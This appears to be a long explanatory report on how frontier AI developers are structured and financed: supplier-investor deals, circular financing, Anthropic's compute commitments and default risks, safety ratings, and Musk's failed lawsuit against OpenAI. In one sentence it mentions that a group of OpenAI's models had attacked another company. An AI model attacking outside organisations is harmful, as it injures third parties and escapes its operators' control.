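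xAI began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC. It had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported the following year. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable mission. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so the duty to the public was gone before SpaceX's shareholders arrived. The case shows how easily a controlling founder can drop such a duty. Yet xAI published its first risk framework after dropping it, which suggests that a company can write safety rules without any special legal form, whatever the rules are worth.

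### What the ratings can show

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered public documents and answers to a company survey and sorted them into 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A panel of outside experts then graded each company. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

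The two companies with mission guardians scored highest, but Google DeepMind, which has none, scored much closer to them than to Meta. The index also counts company structure toward the governance grade, so its scores partly assume that legal form matters. It rates the policies of 2025, before Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise and before Google DeepMind and Meta expanded theirs.

Lévesque compares OpenAI with its earlier selves as well as with its rivals, which keeps the company the same while its legal form changes. The result is awkward, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion while the nonprofit still had full control and made its most expensive pauses after the recapitalization had narrowed that control. This is not evidence that weaker control made OpenAI more careful, because by 2026 its models were far more dangerous, and one group of them had just attacked another company.

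Five companies are too few to separate these causes. If legal form had no effect and every ranking of the five were equally likely, Anthropic and OpenAI would still take the top two places one time in ten. Even a flawless rating that put them there would therefore be weak evidence that their legal structures were responsible.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic already worried about AI and chose unusual legal forms because of that worry, so they might have been just as careful at an ordinary corporation. Google's profits from search and advertising also give it more freedom to delay a model than a company that has to keep raising money has.

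If Anthropic is right about the race to the top, comparing companies becomes even harder. Suppose its structure led it to publish a safety framework, and Google then copied the idea. The structure would have made both companies safer, but comparing them would show no difference.

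## Who funds the developers, and who bears the risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their money from companies that sell them chips and computing capacity, and some of these suppliers also compete with them. Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers much more than it gets from them, so most of the money will have to come from customers. If customers don't spend enough, shareholders would lose first. Lenders and data-center owners could also lose, as could the suppliers, which have guaranteed many of the contracts.

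### The largest deals

Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders are now Amazon and Google. Both are supplier-investors, meaning chip or cloud companies that own part of a developer and also sell to it. They sell Anthropic computing power and build competing models.

The table lists the largest deals of 2025 and 2026. Most of the Anthropic figures come from its filings, CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* and Ghaffary and Torrence's *Anthropic valued at $965 bn after latest funding round, eclipsing OpenAI*. OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) themselves announced the main investors in their private rounds.

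| Developer and date | Amount | Form | Main investors | Conditions | Supplier or rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $41 billion | Shares | SoftBank | Smaller if OpenAI did not restructure that year | Partner in building data centers |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | Shares | Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia and SoftBank ($30 billion each) | $35 billion of Amazon's part depended on later events | Amazon is both; Nvidia supplies chips |
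| Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $15 billion | Shares | Nvidia, Microsoft | Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing | Microsoft is both; Nvidia supplies chips |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | Shares | GIC, a Singapore state fund, and others | None known | GIC is neither |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Up to $42 billion | Convertible notes | Broadcom | Only for paying Broadcom's rent | Supplier |
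| Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $40 billion | Shares and convertible notes | Google | $10 billion at once, the rest on milestones | Both |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | Shares | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Included money that Google and Amazon had already promised | The four leaders are neither |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | About $117 billion after costs | Public offering and private sale | The public, Google, Nvidia and five other chip or cloud companies | Part of it replaced earlier promises | Google and Microsoft are both |
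| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | Shares | Investment funds, Nvidia, Cisco | None known | Nvidia supplies chips |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $75 billion, or $86 billion with extra shares | Public offering | The public | SpaceX had promised most of the money elsewhere | Neither |

The rows can't be added up, because some of the money appears twice. For example, the several billion dollars Google put into Anthropic's May round were part of what Google had promised in April.

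Nvidia has invested in all three developers, and Amazon and Microsoft each own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so these suppliers can profit whichever developer wins. When Microsoft invested in Anthropic, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said the companies would increasingly be each other's customers, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

The suppliers need outside money too. In June 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, sold $85 billion of its own stock, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway, to pay for AI infrastructure (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*). Alphabet's shareholders therefore carry part of Anthropic's risk.

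### Circular financing

In circular financing, money that a supplier invests in a developer returns to the supplier as payment for its products. Suppose a chip company buys $100 million of new stock in Quarry AI, the invented company used earlier, and Quarry spends all the money on that company's chips, which cost $40 million to make. The chip company gets its cash back, reports a $60 million profit on the sale, and owns $100 million of Quarry stock, all for the $40 million it spent making the chips.

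If Quarry's customers pay well for its AI, the supplier has invested cheaply in a good business. If they don't, the supplier's sales to Quarry depended on its own money, and its Quarry stock may become worthless. A useful measure of circularity is therefore how much of a developer's bill the supplier's investment could cover.

Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic by early 2025, as Alba, Ludlow and Metz reported in *Google to supply AI chips to Anthropic in multibillion-dollar deal* (2025). In April 2026 it promised up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion to be paid immediately and the rest as Anthropic met milestones (Fortune, 2026). According to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), the contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus let Google tie the remaining $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted.

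Google bought $10 billion of non-voting stock at Anthropic's IPO (120,481,927 shares at $83 each). It now owns 13.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the final prospectus.

That purchase brought Anthropic cash, but it didn't increase the total that Google had agreed to provide. Before the IPO, Anthropic could still request $20 billion from Google if it met the conditions. Afterward it could request only $10 billion, as Zinner explains. The chipmaker AMD's $2.5 billion purchase also counted toward an earlier promise. So Anthropic already had some claim to $12.5 billion of the $117 billion it kept, and about $104.5 billion was new.

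Anthropic still gained by already having half of the remaining $20 billion. Google's revenue targets would have been hardest to meet in a bad year, when Anthropic would most need the money.

Much larger sums are due to go the other way.

| Direction | Payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Google to Anthropic | Investments by early 2025 | About $3 billion |
| Google to Anthropic | Promise of April 2026, including the IPO purchase | Up to $40 billion |
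| Anthropic to Google | Cloud services, April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion |
| Anthropic to Google and other providers | Google's AI chips, for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion |
| Anthropic to Google | Fees when Google's cloud customers buy Claude | Not published separately |

The $121.3 billion figure comes from the amended prospectus of November 2, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It is consistent with a later preliminary prospectus, which, according to Mint, attributes 31% of Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft together.

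Even if Google pays the full $43 billion it has promised, that would cover about 35% of Anthropic's minimum cloud bill. The IPO purchase alone would cover about seven months. Anthropic must therefore get most of the money it pays Google from customers or other investors. But by funding up to about a third of the minimum bill, Google would also be supporting its own sales.

In May, The Information reported that Anthropic had committed to pay Google $200 billion over five years, more than 40% of Google's contracted future cloud revenue, according to Idaho Business Review's *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026). This widely reported figure is much higher than the firm cloud commitment in the prospectus, which runs for seven years. The $200 billion may include chips for which Anthropic has given only an estimate.

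Google has also guaranteed the rent at five data centers where Anthropic will use Google's chips, which helped Anthropic obtain what amounts to a $35 billion loan, according to Business Standard's *Google helps secure $35 billion funding for Anthropic data centres*. If Claude takes customers from Google's Gemini, Google can recover some of the loss through its stake in Anthropic, its cloud contract and its chip sales.

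### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $518 billion to about $900 billion. They differ mostly because of what each total includes and when it was calculated.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $518 billion | Six partners in the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for later years |
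| About $637 billion | The largest deals named in the October prospectus |
| About $807 billion | The same deals, plus $150 billion for Google's chips and $20 billion for AMD's |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total, published on November 2, for its purchase commitments and leases |
| About $900 billion | The same kind of total in the final prospectus |

The amounts in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* add up to the $518 billion. Anthropic expected to spend $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft, $161.2 billion on leases related to Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion with xAI, and about $20 billion with AMD. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for 80% of the total, which matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

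By late October, the Google and Microsoft contracts had grown, and the SpaceX agreements had reached $120.5 billion. With as much as $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, the total comes to $637 billion. Estimated payments for Google's and AMD's chips raise that figure to $807 billion, matching the estimate that IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* attributes to MarketWatch.

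Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is about $258 billion higher than the $637 billion, even though it leaves out those estimated chip payments. Long data center leases probably explain much of the difference, since some run for 20 years and the leases aren't included in the list of large suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts the payments outside Anthropic's total at $150 billion to $175 billion. Anthropic therefore expects to spend more than $1 trillion, of which about $900 billion is under contract.

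The due dates matter more than the total. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then kept $117 billion from its share sales, for a combined $249 billion or so.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, it would have about $46 billion a year to spend on computing. Its other costs were running at about $22 billion a year, excluding a non-cash charge for matching donations. By the end of 2030, the money available for computing would total about $195 billion. With its cash, Anthropic would have about $444 billion, almost exactly what it owes by then.

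This rough test ignores the estimated chip payments and any extra capacity Anthropic might rent. But it suggests that Anthropic could survive several years without growth. By then it would have no cash left and about half its commitments still to pay.

### An $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's reported losses are a poor guide to whether it can pay these bills. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash. Most of the rest was also non-operating.

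The same kind of charge grew because Anthropic's valuation rose. It was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

Amazon's notes are the clearest example. Amazon lent $6.2 billion in exchange for notes that convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. At the IPO price, those shares were worth $152.8 billion.

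The revaluation losses can continue after the IPO. Amazon's agreement caps its ownership at 12%, which limits how many notes can convert at once, so notes convertible into about 1.55 billion shares remained outstanding. If Anthropic's stock rises by $10, Anthropic must report a further loss of about $15.5 billion on those notes. A large quarterly loss could therefore mean that investors think the company is doing well.

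Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost of the notes, because conversion would dilute their stakes. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and would own 23.6% if all its notes converted. Even if the charge is treated as only an accounting entry, an estimate of Anthropic's value should count those extra shares.

Suppliers' profits should be interpreted with the same care. Amazon recorded a $50.5 billion gain on its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That gain also came from Anthropic's rising valuation and brought Amazon no cash.

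Before the IPO, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Both will now use a market price as a reference, which should narrow the gap.

Operating results and cash flow are better measures of whether customers cover Anthropic's costs. Zvi Mowshowitz points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Cash flow could also become misleading, because Anthropic can pay some of Broadcom's rent with notes, which would add to its debt without using cash.

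### Do the suppliers' stakes weaken competition?

The US Federal Trade Commission published a study of these partnerships in January 2025, after ordering Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information. Its staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers' profits or revenue, as well as rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' other dealings. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud.

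The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for other companies to get computing power and hire engineers. The investors might also learn sensitive technical and business information that their own rivals couldn't see. The study didn't conclude that any partnership had broken the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the partnerships as possible mergers and blocked none of them. In September 2024 it decided that it had no power to review Amazon's deal with Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's British sales were too small. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft did have material influence over OpenAI but had not moved from influence to control.

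The US Justice Department had asked a court, as part of a case about Google's search monopoly, to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but it dropped that request in March 2025.

The partnerships have grown far larger since then. Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic at the time and has now promised up to $40 billion more. The reason for the Amazon decision probably no longer applies, because Anthropic's British sales have grown.

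In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its cloud suppliers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favor their own models. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

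The fees Anthropic pays to companies that sell Claude rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025. If the three cloud companies received nearly all of those fees, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of Claude sales made through them.

Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and sells Claude on all three big clouds, so it isn't tied to one supplier. Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board, according to NDTV Profit. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, such as control over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing. He adds that this doesn't show that anyone has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

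Anthropic is also trying to become less dependent on cloud companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies would provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic itself would lease the computing equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. So far this has shifted some of that dependence to Broadcom.

The evidence of harm to newcomers is stronger than the evidence of harm to Anthropic. Google's guarantees help Anthropic reserve chips and buildings years ahead, and a small developer without such a backer would have trouble doing the same. The suppliers have kept several large developers competing, but they may also have made it harder for new ones to enter the market.

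### If revenue falls short

If businesses cut their AI budgets in 2028 and Anthropic's revenue halved, its share price would probably collapse. In a bankruptcy, shareholders would receive only what was left after creditors were paid.

Anthropic would presumably cancel whatever contracts it could. CNA reported in September that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI division, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, were largely cancelable with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore lose a major customer within months. Google and Amazon are better protected, because Anthropic must pay them an agreed minimum even if it uses less.

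Anthropic could then pay some of its rent in notes instead of cash. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic owes on a five-year equipment lease. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion.

The terms get harsher if Anthropic does badly. The rate rises to 13% if it misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. At that rate, the same $1 billion would grow to $1.90 billion. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, which would give it about $118 of stock for every $100 of debt, at other shareholders' expense.

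A default by Anthropic would spread the losses further. In October, a group including Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to a $63 billion deal to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must make up the difference.

Suppose $50 billion was outstanding and the used equipment sold for $20 billion. Broadcom would have to pay $16.25 billion to bring the total up to $36.25 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion on the whole deal.

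The equipment might well sell cheaply. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialized chips, which Broadcom produces, are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had fallen, other customers would also have less use for the chips.

Google's guarantees protect some data-center owners. Google has guaranteed Anthropic's $19 billion lease with TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner that is supplying space in Kentucky. If Anthropic became insolvent, Google would have to pay the remaining rent or a termination fee. An owner without such a guarantee could be left with a mortgaged building and no tenant.

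Veni Dhir, an investor at ADP Ventures, called infrastructure companies "the biggest guaranteed winners" in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). That holds only while Anthropic can pay. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose its largest known cloud contract and much of its stake, worth $147 billion at the IPO price, and could also have to pay rent on Anthropic's behalf.

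Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, said that guarantees can reduce the risk to each lender but concentrate it elsewhere in the system.

### Savers, households and taxpayers

Mascarenhas and Lipschultz expected Anthropic's stock to join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100 quickly, so people who save through index funds will share the risk. Many funds already own Nvidia, Google's parent, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, whose shares could fall together if AI spending dropped.

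Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that half of the growth in S&P 500 earnings per share came from AI investment. An index fund spreads risk less well when so many of its companies depend on the same spending.

Central banks have begun to worry about the debt being used to fund AI. In December 2025 the Bank of England reported industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. Companies would raise about half of that externally, mostly by borrowing. The Bank warned that closer ties between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans.

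In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. That would be a serious slowdown, though much milder than the 2008 financial crisis. Both analyses came before Anthropic and SpaceX went public and before Anthropic made most of its current commitments.

Households could also pay through their electricity bills. Grid companies may have to build lines and power plants for data centers that later use less electricity than planned. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centers need, but it is still working out how to apply this to capacity it leases in existing ones. In June, federal regulators ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting such large users.

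Taxpayers are less directly exposed to losses. No government is known to have guaranteed the developers' main computing contracts. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested federal support for AI financing but quickly withdrew the idea, and David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. A crash would still reduce governments' tax revenue, especially in California, whose budget has benefited from the boom. Governments might also face pressure to rescue a bank or a large supplier.

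### Is supplier finance unusual?

Manufacturers have long helped customers pay for expensive equipment. A supplier often understands the equipment better than a bank does and can find another user for it if the customer fails. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its large customers.

Broadcom doesn't seem to be lending at far below the market rate, either. Its normal rate of 9% is close to the roughly 8.5% yield that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's junior debt. If Broadcom had charged far less than other lenders, its sales would look more like disguised subsidies.

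But supplier finance has gone badly wrong before. In the late 1990s, the telecommunications equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to new phone and internet companies that, like today's AI developers, expected rapid growth. Many of those companies failed, and Lucent and Nortel suffered large losses.

Defenders can also argue that the contracts are less rigid than they look. Corey Quinn, a cloud-cost specialist at Duckbill, expects Anthropic and Amazon to renegotiate their ten-year deal long before it ends. He is probably right, because a supplier usually prefers a smaller payment to a bankrupt customer. But renegotiating would only move some of the loss from the developer to the supplier.

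The best defense of long computing contracts is that Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, which is why it paid a premium for short-term computing in the third quarter. As long as capacity available now costs more than capacity under a long contract, a developer that ordered too much could probably find someone to take the excess.

A few figures would show whether this remains true.

| Figure | Latest known value | Sign of fragile funding |
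|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 in the second quarter, about $1.70 in the third | Less than about $1.50 |
| Price of short-term computing | Well above the price under long contracts | Below the price under long contracts |
| Google's promised money as a share of Anthropic's minimum cloud bill | At most about 35% | Much closer to 100% |
| Rent that Anthropic pays Broadcom in notes | Up to $42 billion allowed | Heavy use, especially at 13% |
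| Commitments due by the end of 2030, compared with a year's revenue | Anthropic 6.6 times, OpenAI 15 times | Rising because revenue falls short |

The $1.50 threshold assumes that Anthropic's other costs stay at about a third of revenue, as they were in the third quarter excluding the donation charge. Below that threshold, revenue from customers would no longer cover the company's running costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that Anthropic expects pressure on its margins if new equipment arrives before the revenue to pay for it. A single quarter below the threshold might therefore mean little, though a year below it would be a serious warning.

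OpenAI looks more fragile on these figures. Even if it spent all of its current revenue on computing, its revenue and cash would cover less than half of the roughly $750 billion it has promised to spend by the end of 2030.

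## Can courts and regulators hold the developers to their purpose?

No court has yet ruled on whether a frontier developer betrayed its public purpose, and few people have the right to seek such a ruling. Attorneys general can enforce the OpenAI Foundation's charitable duties. Some shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) for neglecting its purpose, but they have little chance of winning under Delaware law. Most actions officials began in 2026 rest on consumer-protection and public-safety law, which applies to Meta as much as to OpenAI or Anthropic.

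### Who may sue

A charity can serve millions of people, and if each of them could sue it, lawsuits might use up its money. The law therefore leaves most enforcement to a public official. Delaware and California let their attorneys general supervise nonprofits that incorporate or do business there, as Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) explains. OpenAI is chartered in Delaware and headquartered in California. The remedies are severe. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, cites a 2018 California case in which a judge removed the directors of a veterans' charity and appointed a receiver after the state won a jury verdict.

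Donors have a weaker position. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, said in 1959 that people who set up a charitable trust may not sue to enforce it. The third version, from 2012, says they may. California courts had already begun to let donors sue. In 2005 one allowed a suit over a gift to UCLA, which had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and then failed to hire a qualified person.

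Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied on these authorities in January 2026, when she let Elon Musk sue OpenAI as a donor (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). OpenAI argued that California's charity statute didn't cover a Delaware nonprofit, but she held that it did, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and did most of its work there.

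Her ruling helps only the few donors who gave money for something specific, because a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust. The ruling also comes from a single trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it.

The Delaware Code normally lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue over its purpose if they own at least 2% of its shares between them. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the minimum is 24,097 shares, so a thousand people with 25 shares each could qualify together. Without the listing, they would have needed about $30 billion of stock.

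Because OpenAI isn't listed, shareholders need about $25 billion of its stock, at this autumn's valuation, to sue over how its directors balance profit and purpose. Only the Foundation and a few giant investors own that much. If OpenAI goes public, the minimum will fall to $2 million, which many pension funds could meet. A listing might increase the pressure on OpenAI to make money, but it would also let far more shareholders sue over its mission.

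Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace some directors, but it has no obvious way to sue them for neglecting the purpose it is there to protect. The right to sue under the statute depends only on the number of shares a shareholder owns or their market price. The trust apparently doesn't qualify, because it owns one Class T share, which has no claim on the company's value.

Even a shareholder who qualifies will probably lose. Courts uphold almost any informed and disinterested decision about the balance. Under the statute, a failure to balance is also not disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. The charter can therefore excuse the director from paying damages. Owning stock in the company isn't a conflict by itself. The plaintiffs' best hope is an order changing the decision. An investor who thinks Anthropic has delayed a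 model for too long could also sue under the same section.

Ordinary members of the public cannot sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose, because its directors owe them no duty. They can sue a developer that has injured them, and those who buy its shares can sue if the prospectus contained a material falsehood, but in neither case would the court decide whether the company had served humanity.

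### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for its office rent. He said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. His central claim was that these conditions had created a charitable trust and that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had broken it. He also accused them of enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of knowingly helping.

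OpenAI answered that the donations had come without conditions and that Musk sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. When Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, the company called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a "pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because the main question, whether a trust existed at all, was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, according to Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. That narrowed the case to claims about the trust, unjust gains and Microsoft's role.

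Musk asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both men from their jobs at the company. He wanted them to give the charity their shares and other personal gains, and he wanted Microsoft and others who had profited at the charity's expense to hand over their gains too. He also asked the court to unwind the 2025 recapitalization and hold OpenAI permanently to safety and open research. A federal judge would have continued to supervise product releases and fundraising that touched on those commitments. In effect, the judge would have had a power similar to that of OpenAI's own safety committee, enforceable through contempt of court.

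Press reports disagree about how much money Elon Musk sought in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Decoder gives a maximum of $134 billion, while CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives $150 billion and calls it damages. Musk gives no total in his April 2026 notice. He asks for the money to go to the OpenAI charity and says he will seek nothing for himself, so "damages" is the wrong word.

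### A verdict about dates

The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In August 2024 he filed the lawsuit that went to trial, though some reports date his first lawsuit to that February. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cutoff dates as August 2021 for the trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. A claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, about the harm before its cutoff date.

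There was strong evidence that Musk knew about OpenAI's for-profit plans well before 2023. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him how high its profit cap was or how much it had moved out of the nonprofit. He said he understood the full picture only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

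The verdict was only advisory because Musk was mainly asking for court orders, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it. She adopted it and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that the claims had been filed too late. They therefore never considered whether a trust existed, whether OpenAI broke it, whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves at its expense, or whether Microsoft helped. The jury's finding supports neither the later statement by OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, that the company had been faithful to its mission, nor Musk's that there was "no question" its leaders had stolen a charity.

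Musk's delay does not prevent the state from suing either. California usually gives its attorney general ten years to sue over misused charitable assets, so Rob Bonta could in principle still challenge the transfers OpenAI made in 2019. But he would have to explain why he allowed the 2025 recapitalization, and a court would be reluctant to undo transactions on which investors have since staked well over $100 billion.

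Musk promised to appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, written after August 10, says he had not yet filed a notice of appeal, although some headlines reported that he had. A party can usually appeal only after the whole case has ended, and part of this one was still open. On May 19, Musk asked the judge to enter an early final judgment on the claims he had lost, but she had not done so when Mondaq's account appeared. His company xAI has an appeal before the Ninth Circuit in a separate trade-secrets dispute with OpenAI.

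If Musk's own appeal goes ahead, it will be hard to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings about who knew what and when. If he won, he would probably get a trial on the questions the jury skipped, and OpenAI could again argue that a donor has no right to sue.

The competition claims in the case are unresolved. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding them and by giving each other exclusive rights to technology and computing. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about Musk's claims, and Swift (2026) quotes her as saying that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". The lead at the frontier changes often, which supports her view. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

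### What the lawsuit brought to light

Musk did not win an order against OpenAI, but his lawsuit forced it to hand over documents that no regulator had published. They include Brockman's private notes from 2017. That September, Musk threatened to stop giving unless OpenAI made a firm commitment to remain a nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman reassured him. In November, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

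One man wrote these notes to himself during a fight over control, and in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company under a nonprofit instead of making the full conversion he had been considering. The notes are still good evidence that at least one founder doubted the reassurances while Musk was relying on them.

A document from 2022 matters more for today's arguments. That February, Altman discussed with Microsoft a restructuring whose stated objectives included removing the nonprofit from formal control. This was nine months before ChatGPT came out and more than two years before investors made their money conditional on a new structure. Investors' demands may explain when OpenAI tried to end the nonprofit's control, but some of its leaders had wanted to do it long before.

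The court record also shows that Microsoft's profit caps were far below the widely quoted limit of 100 times an investor's money. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on the $2 billion from 2021, and initially $60 billion on the $10 billion from 2023. Those initial caps totaled $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion invested.

The $60 billion limit rose by 20% a year from January 2025, so by the time of the recapitalization Microsoft's total was about $104 billion. In exchange, Microsoft received ordinary shares worth about $135 billion, with no limit on their returns. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft might have waited many years for the capped payments. But it suggests that the nonprofit's claim to everything above the caps was much closer to having value than the 100-fold figure implied.

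Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and the jury heard that the arm had generated around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. By that figure the charity became rich, though it could still have been entitled to more.

The trial also reflected badly on Musk. The court saw texts in which he and Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together, which fits poorly with a lawsuit about protecting a charity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that both sides were harmed.

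### Altman's other companies

Altman owns no direct stake in OpenAI, but he has invested in companies that do business with it. One is the chipmaker Cerebras, which has the $20 billion contract that campaigners have asked Bonta to investigate. Another is Helion, which is trying to build nuclear-fusion power plants. In April 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* described Altman's efforts to get OpenAI to back companies he had invested in. A deal with Helion was under discussion at a price that would have raised the value of his shares.

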